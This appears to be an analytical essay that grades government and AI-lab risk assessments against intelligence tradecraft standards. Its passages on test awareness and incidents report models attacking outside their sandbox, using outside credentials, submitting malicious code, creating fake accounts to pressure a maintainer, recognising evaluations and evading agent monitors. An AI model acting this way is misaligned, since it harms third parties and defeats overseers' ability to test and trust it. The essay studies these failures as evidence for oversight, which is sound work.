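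Bengio and colleagues do best on the first ICD 203 standard, the quality of sources. They report solid evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's role in cybersecurity problems. For dangers that depend on future systems, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also separate what researchers know about a harm from how well anyone has measured it. For example, they call AI-assisted fraud and blackmail well documented but add that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

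The International AI Safety Report calls the policymaker's problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. Analysts can make this choice easier by estimating probabilities.

The summary offers little help of this kind. Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. A reader might assume that all three are equally likely. The full document also includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The summary would have been more useful if it had included one or two of those forecasts alongside the three possibilities.

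The writers acknowledge disagreement but don't record it as an Estimate would. They note that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. They don't say how many economists hold each view, or what evidence would change the economists' minds.

The summary's most important judgment may also be the one that most needs a confidence level. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and they write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". But they also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Their judgment therefore depends partly on tests that they think have become less reliable. It may well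 be correct, but ICD 203 would require them to explain how it would change if the tests were misleading.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 explains changes between editions much better than the American agencies do. A page near the front lists what has changed since January 2025. For example, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This edition also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and explains that it does so to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems and avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel. Readers therefore know that the omission doesn't mean those problems have gone away.

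Even a yearly report becomes dated quickly. The report used evidence published before December 2025 and described it as uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. By September 2026, Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, was arguing that attackers had the advantage because defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely. This is one official's view, but a development like this should prompt a review before the next edition.

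### Scoring the British forecast

The NCSC prints the British government's probability scale at the front of its 2025 assessment and uses it throughout. Readers can therefore compare its judgments with events, although the period they cover hasn't ended.

The main evidence is the NCSC's November post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), whose main points Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using security-testing software with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to carry out a breach at the European Commission.

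| Judgment for the period to 2027 | Stated probability | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes cyber threats more frequent and intense | Almost certain (95% or more) | A "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September | Probable hit |
| AI mainly improves existing methods and doesn't create new ones | Highly likely (80–90%) | Attackers used no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no new abilities | Hit so far |
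| More kinds of attackers gain AI tools | Highly likely (80–90%) | The tools are widely available and cheap | Probable hit |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws is AI's most significant effect | Highly likely (80–90%) | Companies issued record numbers of patches, but the reported attacks used familiar flaws | Too vague to score |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences don't improve fast enough | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | No agreed measure of vulnerability | Cannot be scored |
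| Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely (25–35%) | AI agents carry out parts of attacks | Open |

The second judgment is the most impressive. In 2025 the NCSC expected criminals to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale, which is close to what it described eighteen months later. A warning about completely new kinds of attack would have been easy to make and would have attracted more attention.

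The first judgment is only a probable hit because a rise in AI-assisted attacks isn't the same as a rise in all attacks. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month, 50 of them with AI. If the AI-assisted attacks rise to 300 while the total stays at 1,000, AI has replaced older methods without making attacks more frequent. The total has probably risen, since AI makes attacks cheaper and quicker, but the "marked rise" isn't quantified. The evidence also comes from the agency that made the forecast, so an independent scorer would want counts from police forces or insurers as well.

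A forecast's score also depends on when it is scored. On 22 September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. Someone scoring the first judgment that week, sixteen months into the forecast, might have marked it doubtful.

An earlier version of the same judgment looks less successful. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of attacks over the next two years. That period ended in January 2026, eight months before the marked rise. A smaller increase before then would still make the forecast correct, since it didn't specify a size. But if an agency keeps renewing a forecast until it comes true, counting only the last version exaggerates the agency's accuracy.

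The agency's average Brier score depends heavily on the one judgment that is still open. If each range is scored at its midpoint, the three hits average about 0.015, which is excellent. The average for all four judgments will be 0.034 if nobody develops fully automated advanced attacks in time, and 0.134, about four times worse, if somebody does. The open judgment is also the most informative about the agency's understanding of AI.

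The forecast will be difficult to score because the NCSC didn't define "advanced" or make clear whether "to 2027" means the start of that year or the end. The forecast has less than four weeks left if it means the start, but attackers have another year if it means the end. At the present pace, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about tenfold in that year. Martin notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The human role in criminal attacks has also shrunk. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks gave intruders a foothold that people or AI agents could use afterwards. These are signs of automation, but not clearly of advanced attacks.

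Most of the other judgments were easier to get right. The six key judgments contain seven probability terms, five of which are "almost certain". One of these near-certain statements is that using more AI systems gives attackers more to attack, which would be true of nearly any software. As with many of the National Intelligence Council's "relative certainties", getting such statements right is little evidence of a forecaster's skill.

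The British agency also updates its judgments inconsistently. In 2025 it was "almost certain" that AI would keep making parts of cyber attacks more efficient. The summary of NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its yearly review, calls AI "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. Taken literally, these statements mean the agency has become less sure while the evidence has grown. The two claims differ slightly, and the change in wording is probably accidental, but an agency that defines its terms this carefully should explain it.

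The NCSC's public warnings often give no probability. The headline of *Cyber chief* (2026) describes Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which could mean that the attacks are certain or that the country should prepare for them. In the autumn the agency issued a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with projections to 2028, and in December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Readers now need a short list of which 2025 judgments still stand.

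### A "black swan" or a one in ten chance?

Congress has also taken up AI risk. On 31 August 2026 the House Intelligence Committee released a bipartisan review of how well the government had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* credits the reforms with lasting effects on the intelligence agencies. But the committee also found that nearly twenty years of concentrating on terrorism had led the agencies to neglect hostile states, and that they hadn't applied the lessons of September 11 to other work, such as catching spies.

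*House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report* (2026) lists twenty key recommendations, including one to address "Black Swan" risks from advances in AI. The label implies that these risks are improbable, but officials can't use it to judge how improbable they are or how much to spend on them. Two of the committee's other recommendations may help more with AI. Closer work with private companies would give analysts better evidence about unreleased models, and a stronger lessons-learned programme could include scoring old forecasts.

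Two days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* that dozens of officials surveyed put the chance of people losing control of AI at 10 percent or more, which doesn't fit the label well. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department, which was in a fierce argument over military uses of AI. Their experience is relevant, but people who share an employer and a current dispute may also share assumptions.

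"Dozens" gives the number of officials but not their share of the sample. Forty officials would be 80 percent of a sample of fifty but 5 percent of a sample of eight hundred. The answer "at least 10 percent" also groups someone who thinks the danger is small but real with someone who thinks it is almost inevitable. The result is good evidence that some people in government take the risk seriously, but it is not an estimate of the risk or of what officials in general believe.

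The wording of ICD 203 could hide this concern, because an analyst would have to call a 10 percent chance "very unlikely".

The American agencies wrote that it is "essential" for humans to keep control of AI but didn't estimate the chance that humans will lose it. Bengio and colleagues think current systems can't cause a loss of control, the committee treats AI's gravest risks as black swans, and some officials see at least a one in ten chance of losing control. These views may not conflict, because a danger that is absent today could still have a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. To find out whether they disagree, someone would have to ask them all the same question with a deadline, such as whether, by the end of 2030, an AI system will have operated for thirty days despite its developer's efforts to shut it down.

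## How do AI labs' own risk assessments measure up?

AI labs publish much more evidence than intelligence agencies do, but their overall ratings are just as hard to score. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its Mythos 5.1 model does well on six of the nine ICD 203 standards, partly meets two, and fails the one on probability and confidence. That failure is becoming more serious because newer models often identify their situation as a possible test, which makes good test results less reassuring.

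### From capability thresholds to a rating

A lab first sets capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a catastrophe much more likely if a model had them. It tests each new model against these thresholds and adds safeguards if the model has, or may have, crossed one. It then rates the remaining risk and explains the rating.

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It publishes a system card with each model and, less often, a risk report covering all its models. The table shows the main judgments in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Misalignment means a model acts in ways its developer didn't intend.

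| Danger | Threshold | Judgment on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use one | May have crossed it, so Anthropic assumes it has; remaining risk "low, but still not negligible" |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Can stand in for the few experts who could design one | Not crossed |
| Misalignment | People rely on it heavily, and it can reach sensitive systems and hide its actions | Applies; risk "low" |
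| Automated research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI dramatically speeds up progress | Not crossed; risk "low", with less confidence than before |

The biology tests show how a lab gets from scores to a judgment. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions on which experts average 0.22. On a third test, getting dangerous DNA orders past screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic therefore assumes the model has crossed the threshold for known weapons. This assumption is safe, but it gives the company less reason to find out exactly how dangerous the model is.

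Different companies' rating terms aren't comparable. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model with "critical" cybersecurity capability. "Critical" refers to what the model can do, while Anthropic's "low" refers to the risk that remains after safeguards, so the same model could be rated both "critical" and "low".

Google DeepMind also tries to estimate the size of the harm. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company calls its estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, but uses them to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention. This is better than leaving the estimates out, because a rough figure with its uncertainty stated can still show which of two dangers is larger.

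### One assessment against nine standards

The grades below are for the September card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also rated misalignment risk "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, so the main judgment hasn't changed.

| ICD 203 standard | What Anthropic published | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quality of sources | Error ranges, sample sizes, and a warning that one biology test may not reflect real danger; some evidence on research speed redacted | Good |
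| 2. Probability and confidence | Risk is "low rather than very low", with no percentage, period or confidence level | Fail |
| 3. Facts apart from assumptions and judgments | A numbered list of claims, each with its own evidence | Good |
| 4. Alternatives | Other explanations for single test results, but no case for a higher misalignment rating | Partial |
| 5. Relevance to the reader | Links each threshold to the safeguards it requires | Good |
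| 6. Main message first, contrary evidence in view | Ratings on the first page of the summary, followed by results that got worse | Good |
| 7. Changes since earlier work | Reasons for the move from "very low" to "low", and claim-by-claim updates | Good |
| 8. Accuracy and willingness to judge | Clear decisions on most thresholds, but a rating that nobody can score later | Partial |
| 9. Visuals | Charts with error bars and threshold lines | Good |

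The grade for standard three depends on Anthropic's openness about how much it relies on its staff's impressions. Anthropic calls their daily use of the model the "most significant factor" in its judgment on automated research, since the model doesn't seem close to replacing senior researchers. Daily use is valuable evidence because it involves real work, but an outsider can't check it. METR, which tested the model for Anthropic, suspected that staff had overestimated how much an earlier model helped them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had been harsher about the February 2026 risk report, finding that it didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research.

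### What does "low" mean?

A reader of the September card can't tell whether "low" means one chance in fifty or one in fifty thousand. The reader also can't tell whether the rating covers the next month, the time until the next model, or the whole time this one is in use.

The argument behind the rating uses more words of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August claims that undetected severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It also claims that the company's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. In ICD 203, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent. If "somewhat likely" means the same as "likely", the safeguards would fail 20 to 45 percent of the time. Multiplying the two ranges gives a 1 to 9 percent chance of a badly misaligned model that the safeguards can't contain. Anthropic probably means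 a much smaller figure, but if so, its words mislead anyone who reads them as an intelligence analyst would.

Anthropic's rating of the risk from its models stayed at "very low" from October 2025 to July 2026, although the company said more than once that the risk had gone up. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models of summer 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rated the risk "very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. If "very low" covers everything from 0.001 to 0.1 percent, the risk could have grown a hundredfold without changing the rating.

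Vague words also make mistakes harder to notice. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, the summary of its *System Card* (2026) called the alignment risk "low", while the detailed section called it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary 16 days later. A reader would have been more likely to spot a mismatch between, say, 1 percent and 0.1 percent.

Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, after several Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It said the change reflected "increased uncertainty" and that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgment, but this explanation combines them. Anthropic may have raised its estimate of the risk, or it may have kept the estimate and become less sure of it. Doubt about an argument can justify raising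 a very small probability, but an estimate that stayed at about 0.1 percent with low confidence would justify very different spending on safeguards from one that rose from 0.1 to 1 percent.

The evidence behind "very low" was also incomplete. Anthropic found the first three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident there, according to its assessment of the four cases. It happened in January, the month before the first risk report came out. A rating based on known incidents should therefore include an estimate of how many the company hasn't found.

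### How close is the model to the threshold?

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's threshold decisions are "a function of vibes". He says the company collects a lot of data, sees that the new model is somewhat better than the last, and decides whether that is enough. He wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold for new biological weapons.

The criticism is fair for biology. In one exercise for the September card, teams of biologists used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of teams with a plant specialist from those of teams without one, and Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That seems to count against its judgment that the model can't replace scarce experts. Anthropic had other reasons for that judgment, such as the model's weak original ideas and errors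 that only an expert would catch. But it didn't say in advance what result would change its mind.

Anthropic has done so for automated research. One of its tests, CoBench, gives a model a snapshot of the company's code and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85 percent, so readers can see how far current models fall short and track the gap as it closes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release.

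The other part of the automated research threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, has already come close to being met. In September Anthropic saw no such doubling, but warned that its indicators lag. About two months later, METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a wide range. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagrees. With an estimate that close to the threshold, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is not far below even. Readers would learn more from "probably not crossed, with about a 45 percent chance that it has been" than from a plain "not crossed".

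### Where the labs do better

AI labs have a great advantage over intelligence agencies because they can publish their evidence. An agency would expose its sources if it published the intercepted messages behind a judgment about China. Anthropic can publish test scores with their error ranges. For example, Mythos 5.1 has an overall capability score of 162.0, with a range of 158.2 to 169.0. Mythos 5's score of 159.5 falls inside that range, so readers can see that the new model may be hardly better.

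Readers can also use published results to challenge the conclusion. Anthropic argues, in part, that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting secretly. It tests this claim by having a model attempt a hidden task while another model monitors it. With extended reasoning turned off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed 22 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for Mythos Preview. With reasoning on, the figures were 13.9 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 15 percent for Mythos Preview. Each model faced the monitor in use at the time, so these results compare the company's oversight at two dates. Anthropic concluded that the claim was not "significantly weaker". Readers who consider an increase of nearly half in one of the two settings significant can use these figures to dispute that conclusion. The American agencies' threat assessment gives readers no results to dispute.

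In the limitations section of its August risk report, Anthropic also acknowledges ways its argument could fail. For example, models might be better at acting secretly than the company believes, and dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. The National Intelligence Council gave no such warning about its growth assumption in 1997.

Anthropic has also corrected old judgments in public. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, says the company's filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating from very low to low. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, but that it made "other,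 similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Intelligence agencies have also reviewed old Estimates, though usually in secret and years later.

### When the subject knows someone is watching

Intelligence analysts use the term "denial and deception" for a target's efforts to hide the truth or plant a false picture. India surprised the CIA with a series of nuclear tests in May 1998, partly because its engineers hid their work, knowing when American satellites passed over the site. A satellite photograph of an idle test site is weak evidence that no test is coming if the people there know about the satellite.

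AI testers face a similar problem even if a model has no plan to deceive anyone, because it may have learned that certain situations are usually tests and behave differently in them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines models before release. In one test described in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), also reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated.

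A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or act on the thought. The 96 percent figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which the model considers this possibility during ordinary work. If that rate is 90 percent, the model is suspicious nearly all the time and can't easily tell tests from real use. If it is 5 percent, the model can tell them apart very well, and its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

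A model's belief that it is in a test can also make it behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. The model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm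 real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight. Suppose, for example, that a lab thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model would pass a certain test 99 percent of the time. A misaligned one would pass 20 percent of the time if it couldn't recognise the test and 90 percent if it could.

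| Result | Chance of misalignment if the model can't recognise the test | If it can |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 10% |
| Pass | 2% | 9% |
| Fail | 90% | 53% |

If the model can recognise the test, a pass tells the lab almost nothing, while a failure is still alarming.

Test recognition also reduces the amount of useful evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now includes a warning, added six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. Even without test recognition, a lab that sees no failures in 1,000 tests can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. If the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 96 percent of them, only 40 remain, and seeing no failures in 40 tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 percent. The other 960 tests still provide some evidence,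 so the real upper limit is probably between those figures, but nobody knows where.

The same doubt applies to signs of improvement. Help Net Security (November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 3.1 percent of test scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Both could be partly true, and a lower failure rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

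A rating that depends heavily on such tests deserves low or, at best, moderate confidence, and the lab should say so. Anthropic comes close by listing as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also argues that several separate lines of evidence support its claim that hidden misalignment is very unlikely. But two of these, its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones, rely partly on tests, so both would weaken if models recognise the tests.

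Labs can reduce the problem by using sources that don't fail for the same reason, such as measurements of a model's internal workings and records of real use. Anthropic reported that, in internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or started helper agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal behind these actions. Such records are stronger evidence than a test, though 0.01 percent of ten million responses would still be a thousand, and the figure depends on the monitors detecting these actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

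### Today's model and the next ten years

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged the risk from current models to be low. Hubinger also personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*.

The two judgments are compatible because they cover different systems and periods. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 0.1 percent this year and grows by half each year. The total risk over ten years is about 11 percent, and almost three-quarters of it comes from the last three years. An official who read only this year's figure would badly underestimate the risk over the decade, while one who read only the ten-year figure might think today's models were far more dangerous than they are.

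A risk report covers one company's models, while a ten-year estimate has to include every developer. The outcomes also differ, because Anthropic's "low" refers to catastrophic harm, which includes many disasters that humanity would survive. For the same systems and period, catastrophic harm must therefore be at least as likely as extinction.

Frequent ratings can't replace a long-range forecast. A lab could truthfully rate ten models in a row "low" while the risk doubled with each one. If the first carried a risk of 0.01 percent, the tenth would carry about 5 percent, yet each system card would report only a modest change from the previous model. Labs should therefore publish a separate estimate for the next several years, with its own probability and confidence, and say which future abilities or failures of control account for most of the risk.

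## Can an assessment stay independent of the body that pays for it?

An assessment can stay fairly independent of the people who pay for it if they can't quietly stop its publication or dismiss its authors. The Director of National Intelligence had both powers over Global Trends, and in 2025 Tulsi Gabbard used them. AI labs have the same powers over their own risk reports, and they also sell the models they are assessing.

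### How Global Trends ended

On 20 August 2025 Gabbard announced a reorganisation that ODNI (2025) called "ODNI 2.0". According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*, the office had nearly 2,000 employees when she took over and would have about 1,300 after the reorganisation. Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that wrote Global Trends, and withheld the edition it had drafted for 2025.

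In a fact sheet, ODNI accused "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" of using the group to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and concluded that it broke tradecraft standards to promote an agenda "that ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

A complaint of this kind could be justified. Analysts had done much of the work under the previous administration, and deciding which trends matter over twenty years involves values as well as evidence. Global Trends also had weaker protection against bias than an Estimate, since no other agency had to approve the text or could add a dissent. But ODNI didn't say in the fact sheet which of the nine standards the draft had broken. Contradicting a president's priorities doesn't breach ICD 203, which requires analysts to be independent of political considerations. ODNI also made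 no financial case for this cut. It estimated yearly savings of $7 million to $40 million from each of four other closures and reductions, but gave no figure for the Strategic Futures Group.

Paul Pillar, once the Council's senior officer for the Near East and South Asia, thought the accusations sounded "nonsensical". In The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, he argued that hardly any other intelligence product is so far removed from current policy disputes, because the reports look well into the future and describe problems without proposing solutions. Former officials gave The New York Times another explanation, which Straight Arrow News relays in *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's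 national security adviser, denied that the series had ever had a political agenda.

Pillar's argument is strong for the earlier editions, which anyone can read, but it can't show what was in this draft. A forecast about migration in twenty years can also affect an argument about migration now, so such forecasts are closer to current policy than Pillar suggests.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because ODNI hasn't published the draft. The decision to withhold it is weak evidence either way. Suppose an undecided reader thinks Gabbard would withhold a biased draft 90 percent of the time and a sound but unwelcome one 60 percent of the time. The decision should then raise the reader's estimate that the draft was biased from 50 percent to only 60 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). ODNI could have provided much better evidence by publishing the draft with its reviewers' objections beside the disputed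 passages. Secrecy probably wasn't the obstacle, since the earlier editions were public.

Gabbard may have wanted less long-range work regardless of what was in the draft. In the same fact sheet, ODNI announced that IARPA, which had funded the forecasting tournament, would invest in near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant".

### The dismissals three months earlier

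On 13 May 2025 Gabbard removed the Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of intelligence experience. Her office gave different reasons at different times:

- It told the Associated Press that they opposed President Trump, but offered no examples, according to Klepper (2025), in *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief*.
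- Officials cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had deliberately undermined Trump's agenda, as reported in Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025).
- In the August fact sheet, ODNI wrote that Gabbard had removed the Council's former leaders for leaking classified information to reporters.

All three could be true, but ODNI published no evidence for any of them. Critics point to the timing, because a week earlier the government had released a memo in which the Council found no coordination between Venezuela's government and the gang Tren de Aragua. The administration had used that supposed link to justify deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act. Curlee and Feinberg (2026) write in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that Gabbard's chief of staff, Joe Kent, had pressed Collins to "rethink" the assessment, and that Gabbard had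 Collins escorted out after he refused. Julia Curlee is a former CIA analyst who worked in Trump's White House, and Michael Feinberg is a former FBI official. Both are fierce critics of the administration's handling of intelligence.

New administrations often replace senior officials, as Klepper notes. How this affects other analysts depends on why they think the officials were removed. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the firings, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. An analyst who believes this may soften a judgment without being asked, leaving no order for later readers to find.

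Gabbard needed no new powers, because the Director can dismiss Council members at will. Just Security, a law and policy site, observed that no related law had changed and suggested that the reorganisation might be more about political control than the quality of analysis.

### No official successor

No official replacement for Global Trends appears to have come out by early December 2026. Jay Clayton, who took office as Director on 3 August, has reversed some of his predecessors' decisions. Palmer reports that he disbanded a team Gabbard had set up to declassify old files. He was also asking some dismissed employees to return, according to a November NBC News report cited in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). There is no public sign that he plans to revive the Strategic Futures Group.

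Restarting the series would be slow. The last edition drew on three years of research. A new team that started in January 2027 and took as long would finish in early 2030, a year after the next president takes office.

Private institutes publish the nearest substitutes. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) covers the next decade, and former National Intelligence Council forecasters write the Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks* every year. These institutes don't answer to the Director, but they have their own funders. The Atlantic Council takes money from donors, though it publishes under a policy on intellectual independence and makes its authors solely responsible for their analysis. The Stimson forecasters also write about the effect of American policy, which the intelligence agencies avoid. They describe worries about "a rogue America", and that phrase would probably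 convince Gabbard's supporters that long-range forecasters are partisan.

### One official, two jobs

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Clayton in charge of a federal AI task force, which he calls the "Super Intelligence Force". ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its official aim is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. A few days earlier, Trump had announced that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to largely police themselves.

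*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton will lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) found that people in Washington mostly approved of his first weeks. The task force was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

Combining the jobs could improve assessments. Within the legal limits on what intelligence agencies may do at home, Clayton can ask analysts to compare foreign and American AI, which they don't normally do. He will also know which decisions are coming, so analysts can answer the right question in time. The old Office of National Estimates had lost that contact with policymakers.

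The main risk is that Clayton will receive judgments on his own policies. Suppose the Council's analysts conclude that the companies' voluntary promises aren't preventing foreign governments from stealing models. They would have to tell Clayton, who is working with those companies and can dismiss the analysts at will. He might welcome the finding, but if the analysts reported a milder one, readers couldn't tell whether it reflected the evidence or the analysts' caution. Companies may also share less with an intelligence chief who is looking for ways to apply the law to them.

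The gains are greatest for assessments of foreign AI programmes, while judgments about whether American policy is working carry the most risk. Clayton could keep most of the gains by letting the Council's chair approve those judgments and send them to him and the congressional intelligence committees on the same day.

### When the assessor sells the product

If an AI lab decides that its new model has crossed a danger threshold, it may have to delay the release or pay for more safeguards. Otherwise, it can start selling the model. This gives staff a reason to interpret unclear results as signs of safety, even if no manager asks them to. Labs also have a reason to be careful, because a disaster caused by a model they had called safe could ruin them. But the income from an early release is immediate and fairly certain, while the disaster may never happen.

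Two people who left AI companies in autumn 2026 criticized their former employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

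Robinson's criticism is more relevant to the quality of assessments, because he knew how OpenAI produced them. But he didn't specify which judgment was wrong when he used the word "broken", and OpenAI replied too generally to show that its judgments were right. His criticism would be far more useful if he listed the ratings he would have changed and gave his own probabilities.

Resignations can also bias later assessments. Suppose twenty people at a lab assess a model, and fifteen of them put the chance of a serious accident at 1 percent while five put it at 10 percent. Their average is 3.25 percent. If four of the five worried assessors leave, the average drops to about 1.6 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

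Outside reviewers can correct some of this. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how a METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, which a reader of OpenAI's published reports could hardly have discovered. OpenAI says that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

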